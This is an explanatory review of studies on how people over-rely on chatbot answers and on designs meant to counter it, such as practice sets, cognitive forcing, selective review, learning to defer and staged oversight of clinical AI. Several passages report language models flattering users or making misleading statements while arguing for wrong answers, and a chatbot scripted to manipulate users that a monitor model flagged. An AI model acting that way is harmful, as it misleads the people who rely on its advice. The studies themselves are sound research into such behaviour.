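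One way to give people this feedback is through practice questions with known answers. A letting agency could give new staff 20 questions from its own files, show them the chatbot's answers and then reveal the right ones. Jones and colleagues ran what amounted to a small test of this design with language models, because their first four conversations served as a short practice set. The practice changed how people handled the next question, but the researchers did not follow them into later work. Mozannar and colleagues built lessons from practice examples, but these did not help people answer exam questions with GPT-3.5.

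The choice of questions matters because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), early interactions with a system strongly shape later behaviour. Parakh and Feigh cite a study in which people who first saw a correct AI suggestion relied on the AI more than those who first saw an incorrect one. A short practice set can easily mislead people about how reliable an AI is. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, there is a 36% chance that it will make no errors on 20 questions. Seeing errors can also make people too reluctant to use a system, as it did in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments.

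Another way is to plant test cases in people's ordinary work. Airports already do this, as described in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* Software adds pictures of guns, bombs and knives to X-ray images of real bags and then gives screeners feedback, which they would otherwise seldom get because real threats are rare. An employer could slip a few answers with known errors into the chatbot output that staff review, and tell them about each error after they have accepted or rejected the answer.

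Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested planted cases with students who searched for a letter T among L shapes. The T appeared in only 10% of the images, and people often miss things that seldom appear. Adding 50 images with a T, and giving feedback after each, helped students find more of the other Ts without causing more false alarms. In an experiment with two targets, T and O, planting only one of them did not help students find the other. Planting invented citations might therefore do little to help staff notice wrong figures.

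A further experiment suggested that the planted images helped by making targets seem more common, not through feedback alone. Making errors seem more common could be a problem for chatbot users, who also have to decide how far to trust the answers. If 5 of 100 answers are wrong and an employer adds 10 more wrong ones, nearly 14% of the answers staff see are wrong, and they may come to reject too many good ones. No one seems to have tested whether planting errors in the chatbot answers people handle in daily work helps them catch the real errors.

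Delayed outcome reports would suit questions whose answers become known later. The chatbot could save its advice about the tenant's notice period and show it to her again when she moves out, next to what happened. None of the experiments described here tested this with a language model, and Li and Steyvers's participants always got feedback immediately.

Such reports would also have to count answers that nobody knows to be right or wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong and users discover only half of them. If the system counts the remaining 90 answers as right, the chatbot's record will show 90% accuracy instead of 80%.

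Unlike an overall score, a separate track record for each topic could help the tenant decide which answers to check. Neither Jones and colleagues nor Shaw and Nave varied the adviser's reliability by topic. The closest test with a language model, Stringham and colleagues' study of descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses, had mixed results.

Each topic also needs enough checked answers. If a chatbot answers 18 of 20 questions about deposits correctly, its true accuracy on such questions could plausibly be between about 70% and 97%.

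### When a record no longer applies

People who see a chatbot answer one kind of question well can wrongly expect it to do as well on another. If the tenant has asked only simple questions about deposits, the chatbot's correct answers give her little reason to trust it on an unusual clause in her lease. Li and Steyvers did not test whether what people learned on one task carried over to another.

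A record can also become outdated when the model changes. Jones and colleagues switched from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 for their fourth experiment because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in 8%. When arguing for a wrong answer, GPT-4.5 made misleading statements in 66% of conversations and GPT-5 in 84%. Someone who had learned to treat flattery as a warning sign would have found that sign much less useful with GPT-5.

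An improvement in a model can make what users learned earlier harmful too. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, the best rule for the overconfident AI was to accept its answers only above 75% confidence. If an update gave that AI the standard confidence scores, the best cut-off would drop to 50%. A user who kept the old rule would reject about 58% of its right answers, compared with about 2% under the new rule. An employer could guard against this by running the same practice questions on each new version and showing staff what has changed before they use it.

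## Making users think before they accept an answer

Practice questions and track records can teach the tenant how often a chatbot is wrong, but she can still copy its answer straight into a letter. Cognitive forcing adds a step meant to make her think first. For example, before showing its own answer, the chatbot could ask how much notice she thinks she has to give.

The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists, take a "diagnostic time-out" or have to rule out an alternative before they settle on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They argue that people rarely analyse each recommendation and instead rely on a general impression of whether the AI is good. Steps like those used in medicine make it harder to accept an answer without thinking, whereas an explanation makes the answer easier to check.

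| Design | What the tenant has to do | Mental step it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Give her own estimate before she sees the chatbot's | Forming a view to compare with the advice |
| Advice on request | Press a button to see the answer | Deciding whether she needs help |
| Delay | Wait 30 seconds for the answer | Forming a guess while she waits |
| Reason for accepting | Write down why she believes the answer | Looking for support |
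| Hint | Work out the answer from "look at the notice clause in your lease" | Finishing the reasoning |
| Counterargument | Respond to "some leases require two months" | Considering how the answer could be wrong |

None of these methods guarantees that the user will think before accepting an answer. She can look at her phone during the 30-second wait, or write "it sounds right" as her reason.

### The first experiment

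Buçinca and colleagues tested the first three designs on 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. For each picture of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI, not a language model, identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with a confidence score. Others had to either answer first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

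| Result | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's choice of ingredient, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best choice of both ingredients, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing significantly reduced over-reliance on the AI's choice of ingredient, and the three designs did not differ significantly. But when the AI was wrong, people with forcing still did much worse than people with no AI. Forcing also did not improve performance over all the meals, although Buçinca and colleagues had expected it to.

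The overall figures in the table imply that, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. By a rough calculation, d′ (discrimination) rose from 0.22 to 0.49 with forcing, and c (caution) rose from −0.47 to −0.20. Forcing seems to have made people better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but also more cautious about accepting any answer. With the AI right 75% of the time, these two effects on people's scores nearly cancelled out.

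Participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex. On average, they liked and trusted these designs slightly less, but not significantly so. The often-repeated finding that people dislike forcing is based mainly on a correlation. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of answers with the best choice for both ingredients from 2% to 11% in the half who enjoyed such thinking more, and from 3% to 6% in the other half. Only the first increase was statistically significant. The gap was smaller for the choice of which ingredient to remove, where the two halves improved by 21 and 17 percentage points. A significant result in only one half does not show that the halves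 differ, so the evidence for an uneven benefit is only suggestive. The half who enjoyed effortful thinking more also liked and trusted forcing significantly less.

### Hints and partial explanations

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested withholding part of an AI's explanation so that people had to complete it themselves. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but full ones reduced it more, according to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026).

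A path through a network resembles the mazes in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study, where showing the complete path made mistakes easy to see. Hiding part of the path may make people think harder, but it may also remove the information they need to find a mistake. Bo and colleagues tested implicit answers, which are closer to true hints. These led people to reject more bad advice but also to follow less of the good advice. Questions may work better. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI improved people's judgement of arguments more by framing its assessment as a question than by explaining it.

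### Questions about an AI's plan

Language models increasingly write a plan before they carry out a long task, and users can review it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two forcing functions on such plans with 214 people in the UK and the United States. Each participant reviewed GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying the minutes of a meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft.

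Participants first rated how ready the work was. One group (45 people) then chose or wrote an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. A second group (50) picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third (59) did both exercises, and a control group (60) just pressed "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and gave written feedback, which the researchers checked against the planted errors.

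| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Changed their rating of the work | Most often with assumptions, significantly more than with what-if or no exercise |
| Gave accurate feedback | Most often with assumptions, significantly more than with what-if only |
| Accepted work with an error (over-reliance) | Least often with assumptions and most often with what-if, the only significant difference |
| Rejected work without an error (under-reliance) | Most often with no exercise, least often with assumptions, no significant differences |
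| Overall workload | No significant differences |
| Mental demand of the exercise | Lowest for assumptions, significantly lower than for both exercises |
| Perceived helpfulness | Highest for both exercises, significantly higher than for either alone |
| Self-rated critical thinking | No significant differences |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions exercise was the most effective at reducing over-reliance. It did better than the what-if exercise, but no exercise significantly reduced over-reliance compared with the control group. The what-if group had the highest rate of over-reliance, so asking a badly chosen question might be worse than asking none. People found the two exercises together the most helpful, but the combination did not make their feedback more accurate than the assumptions exercise alone.

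A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. It found that the assumptions exercise lowered the odds of accurate feedback compared with no exercise (odds ratio 0.45). But it also makes the tasks with errors look easier than those without, although people's feedback on them was less accurate. Because both comparisons are reversed, the analysis may have counted accurate feedback as inaccurate. If so, it is evidence that the assumptions exercise led to more accurate feedback than no exercise, which is a stronger result than the paper reports.

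### Friction at each turn of a chat

*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, August 2026) tested chatbots with obstacles built into every exchange. Twenty-four people each wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power. They wrote one alone, one with an ordinary chatbot and one with each of six altered versions, all based on GPT-4o. After each paragraph, they rated how strongly they felt the writing was their own.

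| Version | What it did | Ownership (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | Answered normally | 2.00 |
| Hold Reveal | Blurred the answer unless the user held down four keys | 3.00 |
| User Echo | Asked for the user's own tentative answer first | 3.04 |
| Timer Lockout | Showed the answer for 15 seconds at a time | 3.21 |
| Less is More | Replied with one sentence per turn | 3.38 |
| Think Multiplier | Required at least 20 words and replied with about half as many as the user wrote | 3.92 |
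| Elenchus | Replied only with questions | 4.25 |
| No chatbot | – | 4.71 |

All six versions significantly increased people's sense of ownership, their workload and the time they took. A paragraph took 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot. Think Multiplier added 3.41 minutes and Elenchus added 2.96. On average, people wrote faster with no chatbot than with any of the six versions, so the friction cancelled any time the chatbot might have saved. Five of the six versions significantly improved people's memory of what they had written. User Echo, the version closest to having users answer first, did not, perhaps because people could still adopt the full text that the chatbot wrote afterwards.

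People can feel that a text is their own without noticing that part of it is wrong. Chen and Gero planted no errors and did not measure whether people accepted false claims, so their study is better evidence about the drawbacks of friction than about whether it protects against over-reliance. The study also distinguishes useful effort from wasted effort. One participant said that Elenchus gave "directions on what you can think about", but complained that Hold Reveal and Timer Lockout made them think about how to deal with the "sudden loss of info".

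### Starting alone when time is short

An employer could also have staff start work alone and give them access to a chatbot later. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested this with 393 people who played city councillors. In the scenario, a company that had polluted the local water offered to deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents of varying reliability and wrote an essay on whether to accept.

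Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. They could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about their reliability, and lost points for made-up information, repetition and writing errors. Afterwards, participants summarised as many of the documents as they could remember.

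| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled (of 7), 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

With 10 minutes to write, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote significantly better essays than those who got it late. With 30 minutes, those who got it late wrote better essays, but no difference between any two groups was significant. The effect of when people got the chatbot did depend significantly on how much time they had to write. The evidence that late access hurts people with little time is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps people with more time.

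Late access to the chatbot had one clear benefit for people given 30 minutes. Their essays were significantly less one-sided than essays written with no chatbot, though they contained about as many arguments. Eight people who had at first argued only against the offer added arguments in its favour once the chatbot became available. People who had the chatbot throughout were significantly worse than those without it at judging which documents to trust.

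In Zhi and colleagues' tests, the chatbot never misrepresented the documents, so the experiment did not measure over-reliance either. It does show a problem with asking people to answer first. A tenant who asks at midnight because her notice is due has little time to think, and making her start without the chatbot might leave her without a good answer.

### When more thought does not expose the error

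Vejandla, Ray and colleagues tested three forcing designs on psychiatric judgements in *Impacts of Cognitive Forcing and Need for Cognition* (*Scientific Reports*, 2026). Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that 373 people judged the risk of violence with biased AI recommendations. None of the designs reduced the influence of that bias on their decisions, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

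One likely reason is that bias is hard to detect in a single recommendation. In the meal experiment, people could see from the plate that the AI had missed the rice, but someone judging one patient cannot see that the AI rates similar patients from another group as less dangerous. People who think longer may even find reasons to agree with the biased recommendation.

Changing the form of the advice worked better in a related experiment. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose between medical and police help in mental health crises. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When a similarly biased AI only flagged features of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. Like a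 hint, a flag leaves the decision to the person, but it requires no extra step.

### Avoidance, habituation and lost good advice

Some people get around friction when they can. One of Chen and Gero's participants reached the 20-word minimum by typing strings of single letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. A third stopped using the hidden answers and said, "I just wrote it myself." That reduces over-reliance only because the user gives up the chatbot's help. But not everyone resents the extra step. Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 12 other people who had tried both exercises and the plain "Proceed" button, and seven called the button the least useful of the three.

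People who comply at first may stop thinking about a step they see every day. Participants spent about an hour or less on these meal, planning, chat and essay experiments, which is too short to show whether this happens. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research in which people grew used to repeated warnings, though more slowly when the warnings' appearance changed. *Who Does What?* cites alert fatigue among doctors, and findings that cognitive forcing can worsen automation bias.

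Even people who take the step seriously may reject good advice. The rates from the meal experiment give a rough idea of the cost. Forcing raised the share of right choices by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. If e is the chance that an answer is wrong, forcing improves accuracy only when:

19 × e > 5 × (1 − e)

That means forcing improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. The simulated AI was wrong 25% of the time, just above that threshold, which is why forcing made so little difference overall. If it had been wrong 10% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have picked the right ingredient in 63% of meals with forcing and 66% without.

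### Friction only when the risk is high

Buçinca and colleagues propose adaptive forcing as an answer to these objections. The system would interrupt people only in the few cases where it predicts that this will substantially improve their decision. It would base the prediction on the AI's uncertainty about the case and the person's need for cognition. The tenant would get most answers straight away, but if the AI was uncertain about her notice period, she would have to give her own estimate before seeing its answer.

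Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a risk score flags 20 answers that include six of the ten errors. The AI is wrong on 30% of the flagged answers, so forcing is worthwhile for them. At the same rates as before, people would be right about 66.0% of the time, compared with 65.6% with no forcing and 63.0% with forcing on every answer. Most of the benefit comes from not forcing people when the AI is probably right. The gain over no forcing is only 0.4 percentage points, and a weaker risk score would eliminate it.

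Estimates of error risk are least useful for mistakes that a model makes consistently, so the chatbot might not interrupt the tenant when it is confidently wrong. She might also start to assume that somebody has checked every answer that arrives without an interruption.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a related form of selective friction, triggered by signs of manipulation instead of a high risk of error. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot scripted to steer them, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. A separate language model monitored the conversations for manipulation. When it detected any, one group saw a warning, and another saw a warning that required a written response. Two more groups learned about such tactics beforehand, and a control group got no help.

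The control group followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. People who saw the plain warning followed 53.7%, a significant drop. Those who also had to write a response followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either other group. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference, but it provides no evidence that requiring a response improved on a well-timed warning alone. It tested only recommendations that people had reason to resist, so it does not show whether the warnings also put them off good ones.

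*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* addresses another part of the proposal, adapting the support to the person, and treats need for cognition as an important difference between people. But none of the experiments described here triggered a forcing step according to how likely a language model's answer was to be wrong. A direct test would compare using a forcing step on no answers, on every answer, and on the 20% most likely to be wrong. It would also need a group that got the step on a random 20% of answers, because otherwise any benefit could come from interrupting people less often rather than from targeting the riskiest answers.

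## Deciding which outputs a person should check

An organisation can assign checking to someone other than the person who asked the question. A letting agency, for example, could have its staff read a chatbot's answers before tenants see them. This is called hybrid oversight because people and AI divide the tasks of producing, checking and approving work. The agency still has to choose which answers staff should read, since their time is limited and they make mistakes too.

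Suppose the chatbot answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions a month, such as whether a tenant may leave with one month's notice, and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer corrects half of the wrong answers she reads, but also changes 5% of the right ones. She could read every answer, only those that software flags as doubtful, or a random sample. Alternatively, staff could answer every question without seeing the chatbot's answer, and a colleague could settle the disagreements.

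The table is based on four assumptions. The software flags 200 answers, including 60 of the wrong ones. Staff working alone get 20% of questions wrong, their mistakes are unrelated to the chatbot's, and the colleague settles 80% of disagreements correctly.

| Arrangement | Work for people | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 1,000 reviews | 50 | 45 | 95 |
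| Review flagged answers | 200 reviews | 30 | 7 | 77 |
| Review a random 10% | 100 reviews | 5 | 4 or 5 | about 100 |
| Work in parallel | 1,000 answers and 260 disagreements | 64 | 36 | 72 |

Reviewing every answer takes five times as much work as reviewing only the flagged ones and leaves more errors, because the reviewer makes so many right answers wrong. Reviewing a random sample corrects almost no errors, but it lets the agency estimate how often the chatbot is wrong, which it cannot do from the flags alone. The 800 unflagged answers include 40 errors, and the agency will not learn of them unless someone also reads some of those answers.

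Checking only some of a model's outputs can save a lot of work. In *A human-LLM collaborative annotation approach for screening articles*, researchers looking for cancer drug trials combined a language model's labels with manual checks. This cut the number of articles people had to label by about 80%. The F1 score, which combines the share of relevant articles found with the share of selected articles that were relevant, was 0.96 out of 1.

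Parallel work depends on people and AI making different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses for more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than either alone, because their errors differed systematically and tended to cancel out. If the errors of the agency's staff and chatbot had a correlation of 0.25, as Gorbett and colleagues found between models, the two would share 50 errors instead of 20. Comparing their answers would not reveal those 50, and the total number of errors left would rise from 72 to 90.

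A person can also answer first, then see the AI's answer and decide whether to change their own. A review of 52 clinical studies, summarised in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, found that clinicians benefited less from this approach than from seeing the case and the AI's output together. Junior clinicians benefited more from AI than senior ones.

### When a review is worth its cost

Whether to review an answer depends on five quantities. Let q be the chance that the answer is wrong, C the cost of an error and r the cost of a review. The catch rate, d, is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and the false-override rate, f, is the share of right answers that she makes wrong. (In the earlier rule for users, q was the chance that an answer was right and C the cost of checking.)

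Without a review, the expected cost is q × C. With one, the errors she misses cost q × (1 − d) × C on average, the errors she introduces cost (1 − q) × f × C, and the review itself costs r. The review lowers the total when:

q × d × C > (1 − q) × f × C + r

Take the agency's reviewer, with d = 0.5 and f = 0.05, and suppose an error costs £100 and a review £2. If 10% of answers are wrong, a review saves £5 on average but costs £6.50, for a loss of £1.50. If 30% are wrong, it saves £15 and costs £5.50, for a gain of £9.50. The break-even error rate is:

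q* = (f + r/C) / (d + f)

The break-even error rate here is 12.7%. Higher stakes lower it less than one might expect, because the reviewer's own errors also cost more. Even if reviews were free, the break-even rate would still be 9.1%. Below that, this reviewer does more harm than good, however much an error costs. If a reviewer spoiled only 1% of right answers, free reviews would be worthwhile down to an error rate of about 2%.

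The rule also explains why flags help. Reviewing all 1,000 answers loses the agency £1,500. Reviewing the 200 flagged answers, 30% of which are wrong, gains £1,900. Reviewing the other 800, 5% of which are wrong, loses £3,400.

A false alarm may cost less than a missed error. If the reviewer can only hold an answer back and ask a colleague, stopping a correct answer might cost £10 instead of £100. At an error rate of 10%, each review would then gain about £2.55. Employers can therefore make more reviews worthwhile by changing what reviewers are allowed to do.

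The catch rate counts only errors the reviewer corrects, not those she replaces with another wrong answer. It can also fall as the AI improves. AHRQ, a US government body for healthcare research, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when an AI rarely errs, and may look less closely at output that confirms what they already suspect. If the agency's reviewer came to correct only 30% of errors, her break-even rate would rise from 12.7% to 20%. A better model would then make reviewing less valuable, both because it makes fewer errors and because she would be less likely to catch them.

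### Sending each case to whoever does better

In selective prediction, the AI answers only if its confidence score reaches a threshold, and otherwise passes the question to a person. The share of questions it answers is its coverage. A higher threshold reduces coverage and, if correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, also reduces the error rate among the answers the AI still gives. Wrong answers with high confidence scores still go unchecked.

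Selective prediction takes no account of whether the person will do any better. Learning to defer does. A program studies past cases that both the AI and people answered, and learns to predict which of them will be right on a new one. It sends a case to a person when:

P(person right) − P(AI right) > r / C

Here r is the cost of the person's time and C is again the cost of an error. Suppose the agency gets equal numbers of three kinds of question and uses an 80% confidence threshold for selective prediction.

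| Question | AI right | Staff right | Selective prediction chooses | Learning to defer chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 85% | 98% | AI | Staff |
| Repairs | 70% | 60% | Staff | AI |
| Notice periods | 95% | 80% | AI | AI |
| All questions | 83% | 79% | 80% right | 88% right |

Both methods send a third of the questions to staff. Selective prediction sends them the repair questions, which staff answer even less reliably than the AI does, so the combined answers are less accurate than the AI's alone. Learning to defer sends them the deposit questions instead.

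The drawback is that the agency needs records of how accurately staff answer the same questions without help, and those records go out of date. New staff join, and experienced ones may lose skills they no longer practise. The records may also be a poor guide to how accurate staff are when they see the AI's answer before giving their own.

### How often people improve on the AI

Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for it in 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the findings describe systems older than today's language models. The paper reports its results in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

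| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but the pair usually did worse than whichever of them was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed both. When the AI was better, its help improved people's performance by 0.74, more than a weaker AI's help did, but not enough to match the AI alone.

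One set of experiments in the review shows how much the result depends on the person checking. The AI was right 73% of the time both at recognising birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People got 81% of the birds right alone and 90% with the AI. They got only 55% of the hotel reviews right alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. Since the AI was equally accurate at both tasks, the difference must have come from how well people corrected its errors and kept its right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI with it.

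Combining people and AI worked better for creating content (effect size 0.19) than for choosing between set options (−0.27). The difference between the two was significant, but the gain for creating content was not significant by itself. Showing explanations or the AI's confidence did not significantly change the results.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the parts of a task between people and AI in advance. They averaged a gain of 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so they provide very little evidence about whether dividing the work is better.

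There is less evidence on language models. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, January 2026) found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025 that compared clinicians with and without a language model. Many of its pooled results are based on two or three of those studies.

- Diagnostic accuracy was 1.59 times as high with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the estimate is close to useless.
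- Combined scores for diagnosis and treatment decisions rose by 4.88 percentage points (0.65 to 9.12). The likely result of another study ranged from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.
- Clinicians took 0.4 minutes longer with AI, which was not a significant difference.
- Written records improved in quality, yet about 26% to 36% contained or introduced factual errors, depending on how the studies counted them.

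Most of these comparisons show whether AI helps clinicians. Measuring whether clinicians help the AI also requires testing the AI alone, and in studies that did so, adding a clinician did not always improve on the AI's results. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* made this comparison on difficult kidney cases, counting an answer as right if the correct diagnosis was among the first three. Clinicians scored 37.2% alone and 57.5% with AI, while GPT-5 scored 77.1% alone. The AI rarely led clinicians to abandon a right answer, so much of the gap probably came from clinicians who kept a wrong diagnosis when the AI could have corrected it.

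The same paper describes an earlier trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with AI, depending on the workflow. The AI alone scored 90%. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, access to a language model made no significant difference to doctors' scores, though the model alone scored 16 points higher than doctors with or without it. Doctors did better with AI in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, where the right diagnosis was among their first three in 75% of consultations with it and 65% without it.

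### The argument for unsupervised AI

Based on such results, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026 that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, having a doctor correct it is likely to make care worse. Many doctors reject this conclusion. The four writers expect AI to be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

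The essay first argues that language models already match or beat doctors at taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing several chronic diseases. In one study it cites, OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 doctors who reviewed 302 of them. The essay then relies on Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that when an AI is better than a person at a task, the two together do worse than the AI alone. The review of 52 clinical studies supports this finding. The essay attributes the worse performance to algorithm aversion and to doctors losing skills as they rely on AI. Two of the essay's authors have a financial interest in the outcome, since Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai Health and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

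Critics have mostly attacked the first step. Prasad, a doctor who disputes the essay, points out that human experts had assembled and checked the cases in these studies before they were given to any model. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, accepts that AI often does better with a prepared set of facts, but doubts that patients know which facts to give it. He cites the University of Oxford experiment in which people working through medical scenarios did no better with language models than without them.

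Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the Oxford participants were describing someone else's symptoms, and sometimes garbled them. They also cite a study by Zeltzer of 461 real visits, in which an AI questioned patients online and recommended treatment. The AI's recommendations were better than those of the doctors, who had access to the AI's advice. This answers Prasad's objection more directly than another written case would, although the doctors may not have read that advice.

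Better recommendations may not make patients healthier. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* describes a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which a language model improved the recording of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. The trial tested AI as an aid to clinicians, so it does not show how AI would have done alone.

Unusual patients are a difficulty for the essay, which itself mentions studies in which doctors matched or beat AI on cases with atypical features. Suppose an AI is wrong in 4% of all cases but in 40% of the unusual 5%. Half of its errors would then come from that 5%. With the letting agency's figures, reviewing an unusual case would gain £15, while reviewing any other would lose almost £6. But someone has to recognise the unusual case first, and the AI may miss the feature that makes it unusual.

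Another reason to keep people involved is that a second model may repeat the first one's mistake, whereas the Max Planck study found that doctors and AI make different mistakes. That study used written cases, so Prasad's objection applies to it too. But it still weakens the essay's second step, because adding people to AI improved the result. In nearly all the experiments behind that step, a person made every final decision after seeing the AI's advice. They are good evidence against having a doctor approve everything, but much weaker evidence against doctors and AI working in parallel or doctors reviewing selected cases.

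Accountability is a reason to have doctors check AI treatment decisions even if they are no more accurate than the AI. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports a commentary by Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who argue that treatment often has no single correct answer. A patient's other illnesses, circumstances or goals may justify departing from a guideline, and somebody has to answer for that choice. They add that a clinician truly owns a decision "only when the clinician still reasons about the decision". A doctor who approves hundreds of AI orders a day without thinking about them would not meet this condition, so the argument supports fewer and more careful reviews.

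Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, calls the question of who should pay when an unsupervised AI is wrong largely unaddressed, and reports that the American Medical Association insists on keeping doctors in the loop. Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, describes the association's own proposal for dividing responsibility, published in October. This question is separate from existing legal duties to have a person check AI output.

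### Loosening review in stages

An organisation can start by reviewing everything and do less as evidence builds up. Utah is trying this with Nolla Health, a company whose AI began prescribing acne treatments there on 5 October 2026. The pilot has three stages of physician review, as Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports in *Becker's Hospital Review*. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out, reviews prescriptions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. (KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* gives the second stage as roughly the next 500 patients.)

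Nolla also limits the harm that the AI's mistakes can cause. The AI handles mild to moderate acne and prescribes only treatments applied to the skin. Patients check in weekly, and those who do not improve see a clinician. Nolla sends the state monthly reports with the number of patients and any outcomes it has observed.

Checking prescriptions for the first 100 patients can reveal a serious flaw but may miss a rare one. If each prescription independently has a chance e of being wrong, the chance of seeing no errors in n prescriptions is (1 − e)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate and one prescription per patient, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 patients is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

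| Patients reviewed | Chance of no errors, 1% error rate | Chance of no errors, 0.1% error rate | Highest plausible error rate after no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 0.6% |

(The last column is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.)

These figures assume that the doctor spots every error. If she spotted only half of them and the true error rate were 1%, there would be a 61% chance that she found nothing wrong among the first 100 patients. Nolla says it tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That many tests could reveal much rarer errors, provided the test cases resemble its patients and someone checked the answers reliably.

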